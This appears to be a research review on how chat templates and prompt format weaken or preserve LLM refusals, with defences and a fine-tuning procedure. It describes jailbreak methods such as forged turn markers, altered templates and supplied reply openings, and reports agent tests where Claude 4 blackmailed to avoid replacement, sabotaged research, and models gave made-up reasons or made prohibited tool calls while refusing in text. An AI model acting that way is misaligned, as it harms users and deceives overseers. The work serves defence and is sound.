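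Starting a model's reply with an apology can make it refuse more harmful requests. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples, after which it answered most harmful requests in a test set. When they started its replies with a short apology, the attack success rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version trained on 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version trained on about 10,000. They conclude that the model could still recognise harm. But the apology would probably also stop the model from answering many harmless requests, so the result is better evidence that a reply's opening words influence the rest of it than that the model still recognises harm.

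Guo, Chen and colleagues' measurements inside the model are more direct evidence that the refusal signal survives. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the scores for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. They also found that copying the original model's hidden state into the fine-tuned model's last layer restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing. This figure is less impressive than it looks, because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from the last layer's state, so replacing that state almost amounts to replacing the choice of word.

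Other influences can also override a refusal late in the network. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards a compliant persona, which cut its refusal rate from 97% to 2%. Removing the persona direction in late layers brought refusals back to their normal level, while removing a random direction did not. Adding the refusal direction back in late layers partly restored refusals, but adding it in early layers did not. Late effects don't explain everything, though, since the change at the template's last token was visible by half the network's depth in five of Cao and colleagues' eight models.

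### Predictions for missing, altered and forged templates

If this account is right, removing the template's closing tokens should reduce refusals but leave the harmfulness signal at the request's last token. Both happen when only the tokens after the request are removed. The signal remains because tokens can't attend to later ones, and Zhao and colleagues observed that refusals fell. The size of the fall is harder to predict. Unlike Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B answered few harmful requests without any template, and Qwen3-4B was safer without its template than with it.

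Models can refuse harmful requests before chat training. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that base models refused 48% of harmful requests, compared with 90% for chat models. In two of the models examined, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, chat training strengthened an existing mechanism, with the same refusal direction at work before and after. A chat model without its template may still refuse some requests partly because it falls back on this earlier tendency.

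A model should keep refusing under an altered template as long as the substitute tokens can still pass the signal on. Llama-3's good results under Vicuna's template fit this, as does the sharp fall in Llama-2's refusals when Shen and colleagues' search changed only the markers between turns. The effect of a single extra space also fits, because the space makes the model start its answer from a position where it had not learned to refuse.

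But an account that can explain both why refusal survives in some templates and why it collapses in others is of limited use until it can predict which templates will fail. The obvious test is to measure both signals while a model runs in a template other than its own. Cao and colleagues ran each model in its own template, so their results cannot show whether the account makes correct predictions.

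Forged text should do more damage after the template's last token than inside the user's message. Text in the user's message comes before that token, so the model can still take it into account and refuse, but text after the token comes too late for that. Li and colleagues' comparison across 32 models supports this prediction, since the same encouraging text was far more effective at the start of the reply than in the user's message. However, position alone does not explain why imitation markers, which leave the real template in place, often worked when Shen and colleagues typed them inside messages to commercial models. The model may treat the forged markers as real turns.

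Guo, Ma and colleagues claim that an untampered model's refusals are largely independent of the template. This can be partly reconciled with template anchoring, because a model may need some tokens after the request to form a refusal without needing its native template's exact tokens. That would explain why Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 refused about as often in the custom template as in their own.

The rest of their data fits the claim poorly, especially Llama-2's results in the minimal template and Gemma-2's in the custom one. Probes could show what went wrong in Gemma-2. If the custom template left the signal intact at the request's last token but weakened it just before the answer, that would support template anchoring. If the signal was already weak at the request's last token, the custom template must have changed how the model processes the request.

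## Training safety behaviour that holds across formats

If a model's refusals depend on the tokens around a request, its developer can try to reduce that dependence in training. The easiest option, though, is to keep one fixed layout and rely on every host to reproduce it. The model uses this layout to distinguish the operator's instructions from the user's, and refusals sometimes carry over to other templates anyway, as Llama-3's did. But the developer can only find out which templates make refusals fail by testing them.

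The alternatives take more work. A developer can vary the format of the safety examples, train on formats where safety behaviour has already failed, or change what the examples teach so that the behaviour depends less on the format used in training.

There is little evidence on whether varying the layout alone works. Lin and colleagues trained Vicuna with a space before each answer, which mostly protected it against an added space but not against punctuation marks in the same place. If models learn variations one at a time, developers have to train on many of them. Harmless requests need the same variety, or the model may learn to refuse anything that looks odd. Developers can also apply this approach to alternative token splits and to instructions planted in web pages.

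### Training on known failures

Jiang and colleagues tested this on Vicuna-7B, the open model on which their attacks had succeeded most often. They rewrote 60% of AdvBench's harmful instructions in the attack formats, paired each with a stock refusal and fine-tuned the model on these pairs, which is called *adversarial training*. They kept the other 40% for testing.

They also tried two defences that don't change the model's weights. Self-Reminder adds text before and after the user's request telling the model to be responsible. SafeDecoding uses a second, safety-tuned model to shift the first model's token probabilities as it answers. The table gives attack success rates by classifier, in percent, and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness in conversation.

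| Defence | Plain request | No control tokens | ChatML | Generic opening supplied | Tailored opening supplied | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 | 40.4 | 37.9 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 5.8 | 16.3 | 2.7 | 63.3 | 86.2 | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 0.0 | 55.0 | 3.3 | 90.0 | 83.7 | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 0.0 | 2.6 | 33.3 | 23.1 | 30.8 | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 6.02 |

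Twenty passes over the data nearly eliminated successful attacks. After five passes, the model refused almost all requests without control tokens but still answered a third of those in ChatML, so refusing in one altered format did not mean it would refuse in another.

Jiang and colleagues stress the loss of helpfulness. By their comparison, the drop from 6.28 to 6.02 took Vicuna from about the level of Llama-2's 70-billion-parameter chat model to below the level of the 7-billion-parameter one. SafeDecoding reduced helpfulness more, though, and did little against supplied openings.

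The loss also depends on the training mixture and the number of passes. In further runs that mixed in ordinary requests, MT-Bench scores ranged from 5.26 to 6.36. The run that scored 6.36, above the untouched model, still answered 33.3% of harmful requests in ChatML and 17% to 19% with a supplied opening. The same mixture trained for 20 passes scored 5.26 and answered 51% to 66% of harmful requests. The paper is inconsistent about whether the percentages it gives for its mixtures refer to the harmless or the harmful share. No mixed run matched the protection of the 20-pass run on attack data alone.

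Two gaps limit what a developer can conclude from the near-zero rates. The test requests were new, but the attacks were of kinds the model had seen in training, whereas an automated search like Shen and colleagues' would look for formats that the training had missed. MT-Bench also doesn't measure whether the model still answers harmless requests in an altered format, and a model that refused every request in ChatML would have a rate of 0.0 in that format too.

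### Tying the harm signal to refusal

A developer can also train on the model's internal signals. *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) fine-tunes the model so that its harmfulness and refusal signals appear together on harmful requests.

The paper also found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in the model's answer, using hidden states averaged over its first 32 tokens. One common jailbreak, which assigns the model a persona, left the harmfulness signal in the prompt intact but suppressed the refusal signal. Another, in which a second model keeps rewording the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal instead. In both cases, the two signals came back strongly once the model was writing the harmful answer, too late to change its response.

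Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the same for the refusal direction at a template token after the request. For a harmful request, training minimises

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref), with m = 0.5

which reaches zero once both similarities are at least 0.5. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref), so neither signal should appear. The same pair of penalties applies to the averaged answer tokens. Two more terms teach the wording of refusals and hold the model's behaviour on harmless requests close to the original. Nothing in these formulas makes one signal depend on the other. The coupling arises because the model trains on both signals for the same requests, and afterwards the two directions did become more alike in the trained layers.

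The harm scores below cover four jailbreaks. They are a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled so that 0 means the model always declined and 1 means it always complied fully. They are therefore not attack success rates in the usual sense. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: harm score | Over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B: harm score | Over-refusal |
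|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.430 | 10.9% | 0.632 | 9.1% |
| Refusal examples only | 0.157 | 23.9% | 0.257 | 33.9% |
| HARC | 0.092 | 3.5% | 0.133 | 2.6% |
| HARC, then preference training | 0.015 | 10.0% | 0.260 | 5.7% |

HARC barely changed average scores on general ability, whereas training on refusal examples alone lowered them, from 0.714 to 0.630 on Qwen. Only part of the gain comes from the coupling. On Llama, adding the coupling to the other terms roughly halved the average for three of the attacks, from 0.233 to 0.120.

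HARC did least against an attack that disguises the request as a code-completion task, where the harm score on Llama fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. The model barely detects harm in such prompts, so the training has little to amplify. The method also worked on larger models, reducing the mean harm score from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5-72B. At that size, however, it increased refusals on a second set of requests that a model should answer, from 2.0% to 7.4% for Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for Qwen.

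It is unknown whether HARC's protection survives a format mismatch, because all four attacks rewrite the user's message and leave the native template in place. Part of the loss reads the refusal signal from a template token, so a different template might weaken that part just as it weakens ordinary refusals. The part trained on answer tokens looks more promising because it might help a model recover after a bad start, but the researchers did not test this by supplying the start of an answer. HARC also does not protect against someone who can retrain the model, since training on about 160 harmful examples undid it.

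### From chat to tool use

For most models, the largest format change in ordinary use is now the move from chat to agent tasks, in which the model acts by calling tools. An agent's prompt contains tool definitions, a long system message and tool results, and the model's output includes structured calls as well as prose.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares harmful requests in plain chat with two tool-enabled versions of similar requests. Models refused 44% to 76% of the chat requests but often complied with the tool versions. The refusal direction influenced tool calls but explained only part of the failure.

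A model can refuse in its text and comply through tool calls in the same turn. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes a leading model that cited data protection rules in reply to a pharmaceutical request while calling tools to query clinical data and export a regulatory document. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also found models refusing in text while making prohibited tool calls. An evaluator who reads only the text would record these as refusals.

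Anthropic's Claude 4 shows how such a gap can arise in a commercial model. In fictional tests of what the company calls *agentic misalignment*, the model works as an agent with a strong goal, learns that someone plans to shut it down or replace it, and has an unethical way to prevent this. Claude 4 sometimes resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all of the data used to teach Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat without tool use. That had been enough when people mainly used the models for chat.

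The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded the bad behaviour, but the behaviour declined during further reinforcement learning, even in their baseline run. They concluded that safety training had left a gap, where the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one small experiment that supports this, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The safety behaviour seems to have been partly tied to the name, much as refusals are tied to a template.

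Kutasov and colleagues tested whether more varied formats would help by altering reinforcement learning tasks built around a harmful request. They left the user's message unchanged, but added tool definitions and replaced short or missing system messages with longer, more varied ones. The tools were never useful for the task, and a human user was always present. Models whose training included some of these altered tasks improved faster on the agent tests. The researchers describe this gain as "small but significant" in their results, but as substantial in their introduction.

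Changing the content of the examples had a much larger effect. The next table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after fine-tuning on different data, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Added training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agent scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
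| Similar scenarios, with the model also explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Chat in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | – | 19% |

The data in the second row closely match the tests in format and situation but helped little. The advice data contain no agent tasks, and the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. Yet a small amount of advice data was enough, provided that another copy of Claude had rewritten the answers using the company's *constitution*, a document describing how Claude should think and behave.

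Training on near-copies of a test also makes the test's score less informative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those scenarios and scored 0% on the agentic misalignment tests.

### Separating layout from situation

An agent task differs from a chat in more than layout. The model pursues a goal of its own, its actions have consequences, and behaving well may mean accepting its own replacement. If the model fails, the cause could be unfamiliar tokens, an unfamiliar choice, or both.

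ChatBug's template changes and Lin and colleagues' added space alter only the layout and leave the wording of the request unchanged. Their results are therefore the strongest evidence that format alone can weaken refusals, but they cover only chat.

Anthropic's experiment with tool definitions comes close to isolating the effect of layout in training. It kept the user's message fixed, but the new system messages also changed the content, and some described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable. The gain could come as much from practice with those arguments as from the tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* uses similar but not identical requests, and it compares tool calls with written answers, which are different kinds of compliance. An older result cited in *Mind the GAP* is even harder to interpret. A browser agent running on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful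 tasks that the model refused in chat, but people had rewritten the prompts for the agent.

Kutasov and colleagues also varied the format of the training material while keeping its information nearly constant. They taught a model about Claude's constitution using either documents, such as blog posts and reports, or the same material rewritten as questions and answers in chat. Documents led to better factual recall and less fabrication, but the two formats performed nearly equally on open-ended questions about values. So the best format depends on whether the aim is to teach facts or behaviour.

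None of these experiments puts the same dilemma, with the same goals and stakes, into both a plain chat and a full agent format. Until one does, the share of the agent problem due to layout remains a guess, though Anthropic's figures suggest it is the smaller share.

### Teaching the reasons first

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that chat training can affect how models behave as agents. A *model spec*, such as Claude's constitution, is a document that describes how a model should behave. *Midtraining* is an extra stage between pretraining and the later training on conversations. In this stage, the researchers trained models on synthetic documents that discussed the spec and the reasons behind it, without a chat template. They then fine-tuned the models on single-turn conversations that followed the spec.

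An experiment with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B shows that documents used earlier in training can change how a model generalises from later examples. One copy was trained on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. Both were then trained on identical conversations about cheese. The first went on to prefer cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

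The safety test placed the models in the role of company email agents that discover they may be replaced. It involved long contexts and tool use, which the training conversations lacked. The combined training cut the misalignment rate from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on the conversations alone, even with written-out reasoning, left the rates at 48% and 14%, respectively.

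The documents may not be necessary. With up to 80,000 conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without them. Midtraining gave similar results with 10 to 60 times fewer conversations, depending on the model and the type of data. With or without midtraining, training on single-turn chat carried over to a very different format, so a lack of agent examples cannot fully explain Claude 4's failures.

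Explaining the reasons for rules also changed how models applied them. After training on a spec that only listed rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. The rate was 12% when the spec had more detailed rules and 2% when it explained the values behind the rules.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports a similar result for Gemini 3 Flash. Training on single-turn advice conversations improved all four safety evaluations, two of which used tools. But because the new data contained no tool calls, some versions became worse at using tools. Such a model may give a made-up reason for not calling a tool, which an evaluator can mistake for a principled refusal. Mixing in the model's ordinary training data reduced the problem. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement learning towards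 broadly and persistently beneficial models* that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios also improved behaviour outside the training domains.

Other attempts at midtraining have failed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs choosing well in fictional scenarios. After reasoning training, the model did no better on agent evaluations than one trained without the documents. This does not directly contradict the Qwen results, because OpenAI's documents described good choices rather than a spec, and OpenAI deliberately left safety examples out of the later training.

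Baines, Bostock and colleagues raise a more serious doubt in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They invented a job assigning crews to trading ships and trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules for that job. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,192 chat examples in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. In tests where the charter and price favoured different crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) to favour price over the charter cut this to 13%.

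The effect of midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that the later examples never demonstrated. In a version of the experiment where those examples clearly favoured the charter, midtraining raised compliance with two such rules from 19% to 53%. The setting is artificial, and most conditions had only one training run. But real training mixtures probably contain some examples that conflict with a spec, and chat evaluations may not reveal the damage. The model that had switched to choosing the lowest price still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the model that followed it.

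## Fine-tuning a model without weakening its refusals

Companies usually adapt a finished chat model to their own work by fine-tuning it on examples of the task. The standard advice is to format those examples exactly as requests will appear in use, because a mismatch can lower accuracy. In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that following this advice can weaken refusals. When they used the same template for fine-tuning and testing, their models often answered many more harmful requests than before fine-tuning, even though the training data were harmless. The models refused much more reliably when one part of the prompt differed between fine-tuning and testing.

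A *safety prompt* is a system message telling the model to avoid harmful or illegal content. Lyu and colleagues fine-tune without a safety prompt and add one at deployment, a method they call Pure Tuning, Safe Testing. Meta had done something similar while making Llama-2. It generated safe answers with a safety prompt, then trained the model on those answers without the prompt.

### Adding the safety prompt only in use

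In the main experiment, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three times for each template. They then tested the fine-tuned models on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 plain requests for malware, illegal drugs, phishing messages and disinformation. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. Lyu and colleagues wrote DirectHarm4 because AdvBench, an existing test set, missed much of the loss of safety. One fine-tuned model had an attack success rate of 0.3% on AdvBench and 11.0% on DirectHarm4.

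The "native" template below puts the question between Llama-2's own markers. "Alpaca wording" adds a generic introduction and headings from an older instruction dataset. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by accuracy on math problems, both in percent.

| Template in fine-tuning | Tested in native | Tested in native with Alpaca wording | Tested in native with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
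| Not fine-tuned | 2.8 / 20.3 | 4.8 / 20.6 | 0.0 / 6.5 |
| Native | 11.0 / 33.4 | 20.5 / 24.7 | 1.1 / 30.0 |
| Native with Alpaca wording | 8.1 / 15.6 | 46.4 / 33.1 | 1.0 / 21.8 |
| Native with safety prompt | 6.8 / 31.6 | 18.9 / 31.0 | 18.1 / 33.5 |
| No control tokens | 7.8 / 31.9 | 9.4 / 27.0 | 0.4 / 23.8 |
| No control tokens, Alpaca wording | 4.9 / 21.3 | 11.0 / 32.2 | 0.1 / 24.0 |

Using the safety prompt both during and after fine-tuning gave an attack success rate of 18.1%, compared with 11.0% when it was never used. Adding it only after fine-tuning gave a rate of 1.1% but lowered accuracy by about three points. The model fine-tuned with the safety prompt refused more reliably when the prompt was then removed.

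Using different templates for fine-tuning and testing is not enough by itself to preserve refusals. The model fine-tuned in the native template did worse when tested with Alpaca wording than with the native template. Changing the wording can also wipe out the benefit of fine-tuning. After training with Alpaca wording, the model solved 15.6% of the problems when tested without it, fewer than before fine-tuning. A safety prompt that the model had not seen during fine-tuning worked in every case.

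The same was true of Self-Reminder, the defence that adds safety instructions around the user's request. Using it during both fine-tuning and testing gave an attack success rate of 21.5%, while fine-tuning in the native template and adding it only for testing gave 0.2%. Swapping one safety prompt for another was less effective, as a model fine-tuned with Meta's prompt and tested with Self-Reminder still answered 6.9% of the harmful requests.

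In a conference presentation, Lyu and colleagues guess that fine-tuning overwrites the model's behaviour in the training template, and that in a different template the model can still apply the new skill while following the safety instructions there. This guess is compatible with the study of 138 fine-tuned models, in which the signal of harm survived at the end of the request but faded just before the answer.

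The method also helped with other models and data, as the attack success rates on DirectHarm4 show:

| Model and training data | Before fine-tuning, with safety prompt | Safety prompt in both | Safety prompt only in use | Safety prompt in neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 0.0% | 18.1% | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GSM8K | 0.8% | 27.0% | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 4.5% | 48.0% | 19.0% | 77.3% |
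| Llama-2-7B, medical conversations | 1.1% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, general reasoning | 0.8% | 21.5% | 2.5% | 36.3% |

Mistral still answered nearly a fifth of the requests, so a large safety problem can remain after using the method. The method lowered mathematics accuracy by less than one percentage point for GPT-3.5 and Mistral. Lyu and colleagues ran the general reasoning experiment only once. In that run, the model scored 46.8% on difficult science questions when the safety prompt was added after fine-tuning and 40.5% when it was present throughout.

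Protection was also weaker against deliberate attacks. When the researchers added strings of text optimised to defeat Llama-2's refusals, attacks succeeded 15.0% of the time with the method and 36.7% of the time with the native template throughout. They succeeded 2.0% of the time against the original model with a safety prompt.

Adding safety examples to the training data is a good complement to adding the safety prompt only in use. With 2,483 harmful requests and safe answers mixed in, Llama-2 answered at most 3.5% of DirectHarm4 under every combination of the three native variants. But most of those requests were short and direct. Lyu and colleagues also wrote 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end with a harmful request. Models trained on the safety examples and tested in their training template answered 12% to 14% of these. When the safety prompt was added only in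 use, they answered 4% after training in the native template and 1% after training with Alpaca wording.

### Evidence from newer models

All of these models are old, and training on mathematics problems may do less damage to newer ones. Cao and colleagues found that GSM8K weakened refusals in only one of seven more recent chat models, whereas the general instructions in the Alpaca dataset weakened them in all seven. The training recipe may matter too. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B became substantially less safe after training on GSM8K, but Cao and colleagues found the model's refusals intact after training on the same problems.

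The closest later test varied the control tokens instead of the safety prompt. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on general instructions, with or without control tokens, and tested them all in their chat templates. Ordinary fine-tuning with control tokens raised the attack success rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, from 12.2% to 22.5% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 17.7% to 31.9% for Qwen2.5-3B. Without control tokens, both rates stayed within 0.1 percentage points of their original values.

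Results for Gemma-2-2B were mixed. On another test set, SORRY-Bench, its failure rate rose from 16.0% to 53.2% after training with control tokens, but only to 28.7% after training without them. On HarmBench, the version trained without control tokens did worse, at 20.4% against 13.3%. Leaving out the tokens also removed most of the benefit of training. Scores for overlap with reference answers rose from between 20 and 22 to about 24, compared with 29 or 30 with the tokens.

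Budathoki and colleagues also trained the small models to imitate a larger model's token probabilities, which is called *distillation*. After distillation without control tokens, Gemma answered 19.2% of SORRY-Bench requests in its chat template, close to the original model's 16.0%. Tested without control tokens, it answered 41.0%, about double the original model's 19.9%. The rates for Llama and Qwen also rose much more without control tokens than in the chat template, although this was not true of Llama on HarmBench. A test of the chat product would therefore miss part of the damage.

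Research on deliberately bad training data gives a stronger reason to test the training format. *Inoculation prompting* trains a model on bad behaviour under a system prompt that accounts for it, then removes the prompt when the model is used. The original paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the behaviour rarely appeared by default but that similar prompts easily brought it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that even harmless system prompts could bring it back, including one that asked GPT-4.1 to be truth-seeking.

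Mixing bad data with good data can hide the problem in the same way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the examples contained insecure code. On standard questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, for example by endorsing harm to people. The rate was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the code examples. Training on ordinary task data is a much milder case, but good results with the production prompt don't prove that training did no damage under other prompts.

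Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) did the reverse of what Lyu and colleagues recommend. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, they trained a small reasoning model with a safety prompt and tested it without one. Its rate of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. This is consistent with the earlier findings because the training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones, and the safety prompt produced more good answers to reward. In task training, by contrast, the model repeatedly sees the safety prompt before examples that never call for a refusal. Latif and colleagues did not isolate the effect of removing the prompt, and another training method that used the same safety prompt barely improved safety.

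### Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning

A company may also download a fine-tuned model or buy training data, and later discover that the training data contained harmful examples. Repairing the model also requires a template, and the company may not know which one the attacker used. Guo, Ma and colleagues studied this problem with Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

They trained each model on a useful task together with 1,500 harmful examples. The tasks were writing database queries in the language SQL, summarising dialogues and writing shell commands. The harmful training used the native template, a minimal one or a custom one, and in each case the model ended up answering about 60% of harmful requests. Guo and colleagues then tried four existing repairs:

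- Rollback returns a small subset of the weights towards their original values.
- RESTA adds a precomputed set of weight changes that stands for safety.
- Soft-SFT fine-tunes on refusals, with different weights for different tokens so that the effect reaches beyond the opening words.
- SSRD corrects the model's hidden states.

Their own method uses two fixed copies of the model as teachers. For harmful requests, the teacher is the original model, which still refuses, and for task examples it is the tampered model, which has the skill the company wants to keep. The model being repaired starts as a copy of the tampered one and is trained to match the relevant teacher's next-token probabilities.

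Let q(v) be the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) the repaired model's. K is the set of tokens that the teacher considers most likely, typically 50 of them, and q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities of all other tokens. The loss at each position is

ℓ = Σ q(v) log(q(v) ÷ p(v)) + q̄ log(q̄ ÷ p̄), with the sum over v in K

Suppose K contains only the first word of a refusal. If the original model gives that word a probability of 0.9 and the tampered model gives it 0.1, the loss is 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76. The loss falls to zero when the repaired model also gives the word a probability of 0.9. On task examples, the teacher is the tampered model. The repaired model starts as an exact copy of it, so the loss starts at zero and training changes the model's behavior on them little.

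The next table shows results for Llama-2 after harmful training in the native template. The defenders also used the native template for every repair, then tested the repaired models in all three templates. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the accuracy on SQL queries, both in percent.

| Llama-2-7B | Minimal template | Native template | Custom template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before tampering | 18.6 / 0.0 | 1.7 / 0.0 | 0.9 / 0.0 |
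| Rollback | 42.3 / 29.7 | 30.9 / 58.8 | 2.3 / 56.3 |
| RESTA | 24.1 / 35.1 | 6.3 / 60.0 | 0.6 / 58.4 |
| Soft-SFT | 36.4 / 0.1 | 6.3 / 35.8 | 5.9 / 0.0 |
| SSRD | 22.3 / 45.8 | 3.1 / 58.2 | 1.1 / 57.5 |
| Two teachers | 19.7 / 59.8 | 2.4 / 62.6 | 0.9 / 62.1 |

After repair with RESTA, the model answered about 44 of 700 harmful requests in the native template and about 169 in the minimal one. A team that allows at most 10% of harmful requests to be answered would approve the repair after testing in the native template but reject it after testing in the minimal one. The original Llama-2 already answered about 130 of the requests in the minimal template, so only about 39 of the 169 reflect an incomplete repair. The repaired model's SQL accuracy also fell from 60.0% to 35.1%.

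Guo and colleagues describe the higher rates in the minimal template as a rebound that affects every repair. For their own method, the rate was only slightly higher than the original model's. This is expected because the method trains the model to copy the original's refusals, and there is no refusal to copy when the original answers a request. Gemma-2 is a puzzling exception. After harmful training and repair in the custom template, it answered 9.3% of the requests in that template, although the original model it learned from answered about half.

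Repairing the model in the wrong template was a more serious problem. When the harmful training used Llama-2's native template and the two-teacher repair used the minimal one, the model still answered 26.0% of harmful requests in the native template, even with 6,500 repair examples. When both used the native template, 1,500 examples were enough to lower the rate to 2.4%.

Repair can also fail when the defender knows the attacker's template. After harmful training in the custom template, Llama-2 answered 65.0% of harmful requests. A RESTA repair in the same template lowered the rate only to 62.1%, and rollback raised it to 87.0%.

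On current evidence, the native template is the best choice for the two-teacher method. On the SQL task, repairing with it lowered the attack success rate in that template to between 2.1% and 11.1% for all three models, whichever template the attacker had used, and the models kept their skill at the task. But most of these tests used only the repair template, so they don't show whether the models still behaved harmfully in the attacker's template. The method also requires the original model's weights, so a company that has only the tampered copy cannot use it.

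### Which parts of the format should match

The standard advice and the findings of Lyu and colleagues conflict less when the template's control tokens and system message are considered separately. Their main recipe keeps the control tokens the same and changes only the system message.

Fine-tuning should normally use the same control tokens as deployment. Omitting them may preserve more refusals in chat, but the model learns much less of the intended skill, and its refusals can still be weakened when prompts are in plain text. Omitting the tokens also adds little protection if the deployed model will have a safety prompt. In the Llama-2 experiment, it lowered the attack success rate from 1.1% to 0.4% and mathematics accuracy from 30.0% to 23.8%.

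The wording and layout of the task should also match between fine-tuning and deployment, because changing them caused the largest losses of accuracy and did not reliably protect refusals. The safety prompt is the only part to leave out of fine-tuning. If a system message contains both task and safety instructions, a team can fine-tune with the task instructions alone and add the safety instructions at deployment. For the medical conversations, Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned with only the instruction to act as a doctor, then put the safety prompt before that instruction at deployment.

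The evidence for leaving out the safety prompt during fine-tuning comes from three models released in 2023, so a team should check that the method still works on its own model. The safety prompt can also make a model less helpful, which is why Meta removed it from Llama-2's default settings. Measuring accuracy on a narrow task won't show whether a model has started to refuse harmless requests.

### A procedure for fine-tuning and release

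1. Before training, test the starting model on harmful requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and the task itself. Do this in the native template with and without the safety prompt, and in at least one other template. Without these figures, a weakness in the original model can look like damage from fine-tuning.

2. Fine-tune in the native template, with the task instructions and layout that the product will use but without the safety prompt. Include some safety examples, and write a few of them in the style of the task data. Check the handling of padding before a long run, because errors there can do damage of their own.

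3. Keep one template out of all training and repair, and use it only for testing. A minimal template is a good choice because it exposed weaknesses in Guo and colleagues' models that the native template did not.

4. Add the safety prompt and repeat the tests from step 1 on the exact model that will go into use. Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed shifted harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, also saw large variations after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A good result for one training run therefore doesn't clear the next.

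5. Test the training format too, without the safety prompt, and include harmful requests that resemble the training examples. If refusals hold only when the safety prompt is present, anyone who can remove or replace that prompt can get around them.

6. Use several sets of harmful requests and report refusals of harmless requests separately. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTune*, a software library for measuring and repairing this kind of damage, average refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect average, so they report refusals of harmless requests as a figure of their own.

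7. If refusals have weakened, add safety examples and train again from the starting model. If the training data were harmful and retraining is impractical, repair the model in its native template. Then repeat every test, including the one in the template kept out of training, and compare the results with the starting model's.

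## Serving the model with the template it was trained on

A model can pass every test in the template it was trained on and still fail if the server builds its prompts differently. Older machine-learning systems had the same problem, usually with a mismatch in a *feature*, a measured input to the model. Google Play's app recommendation team compared training data with serving logs from the same day and found that a few features always present in training were always missing in deployment. Fixing this raised the install rate on the store's main page by 2%. Another team, working on machine learning for collecting in-app customer feedback, found that a text feature was lowercase in deployment but had capitals in training, because separate programs prepared the two sets of data.

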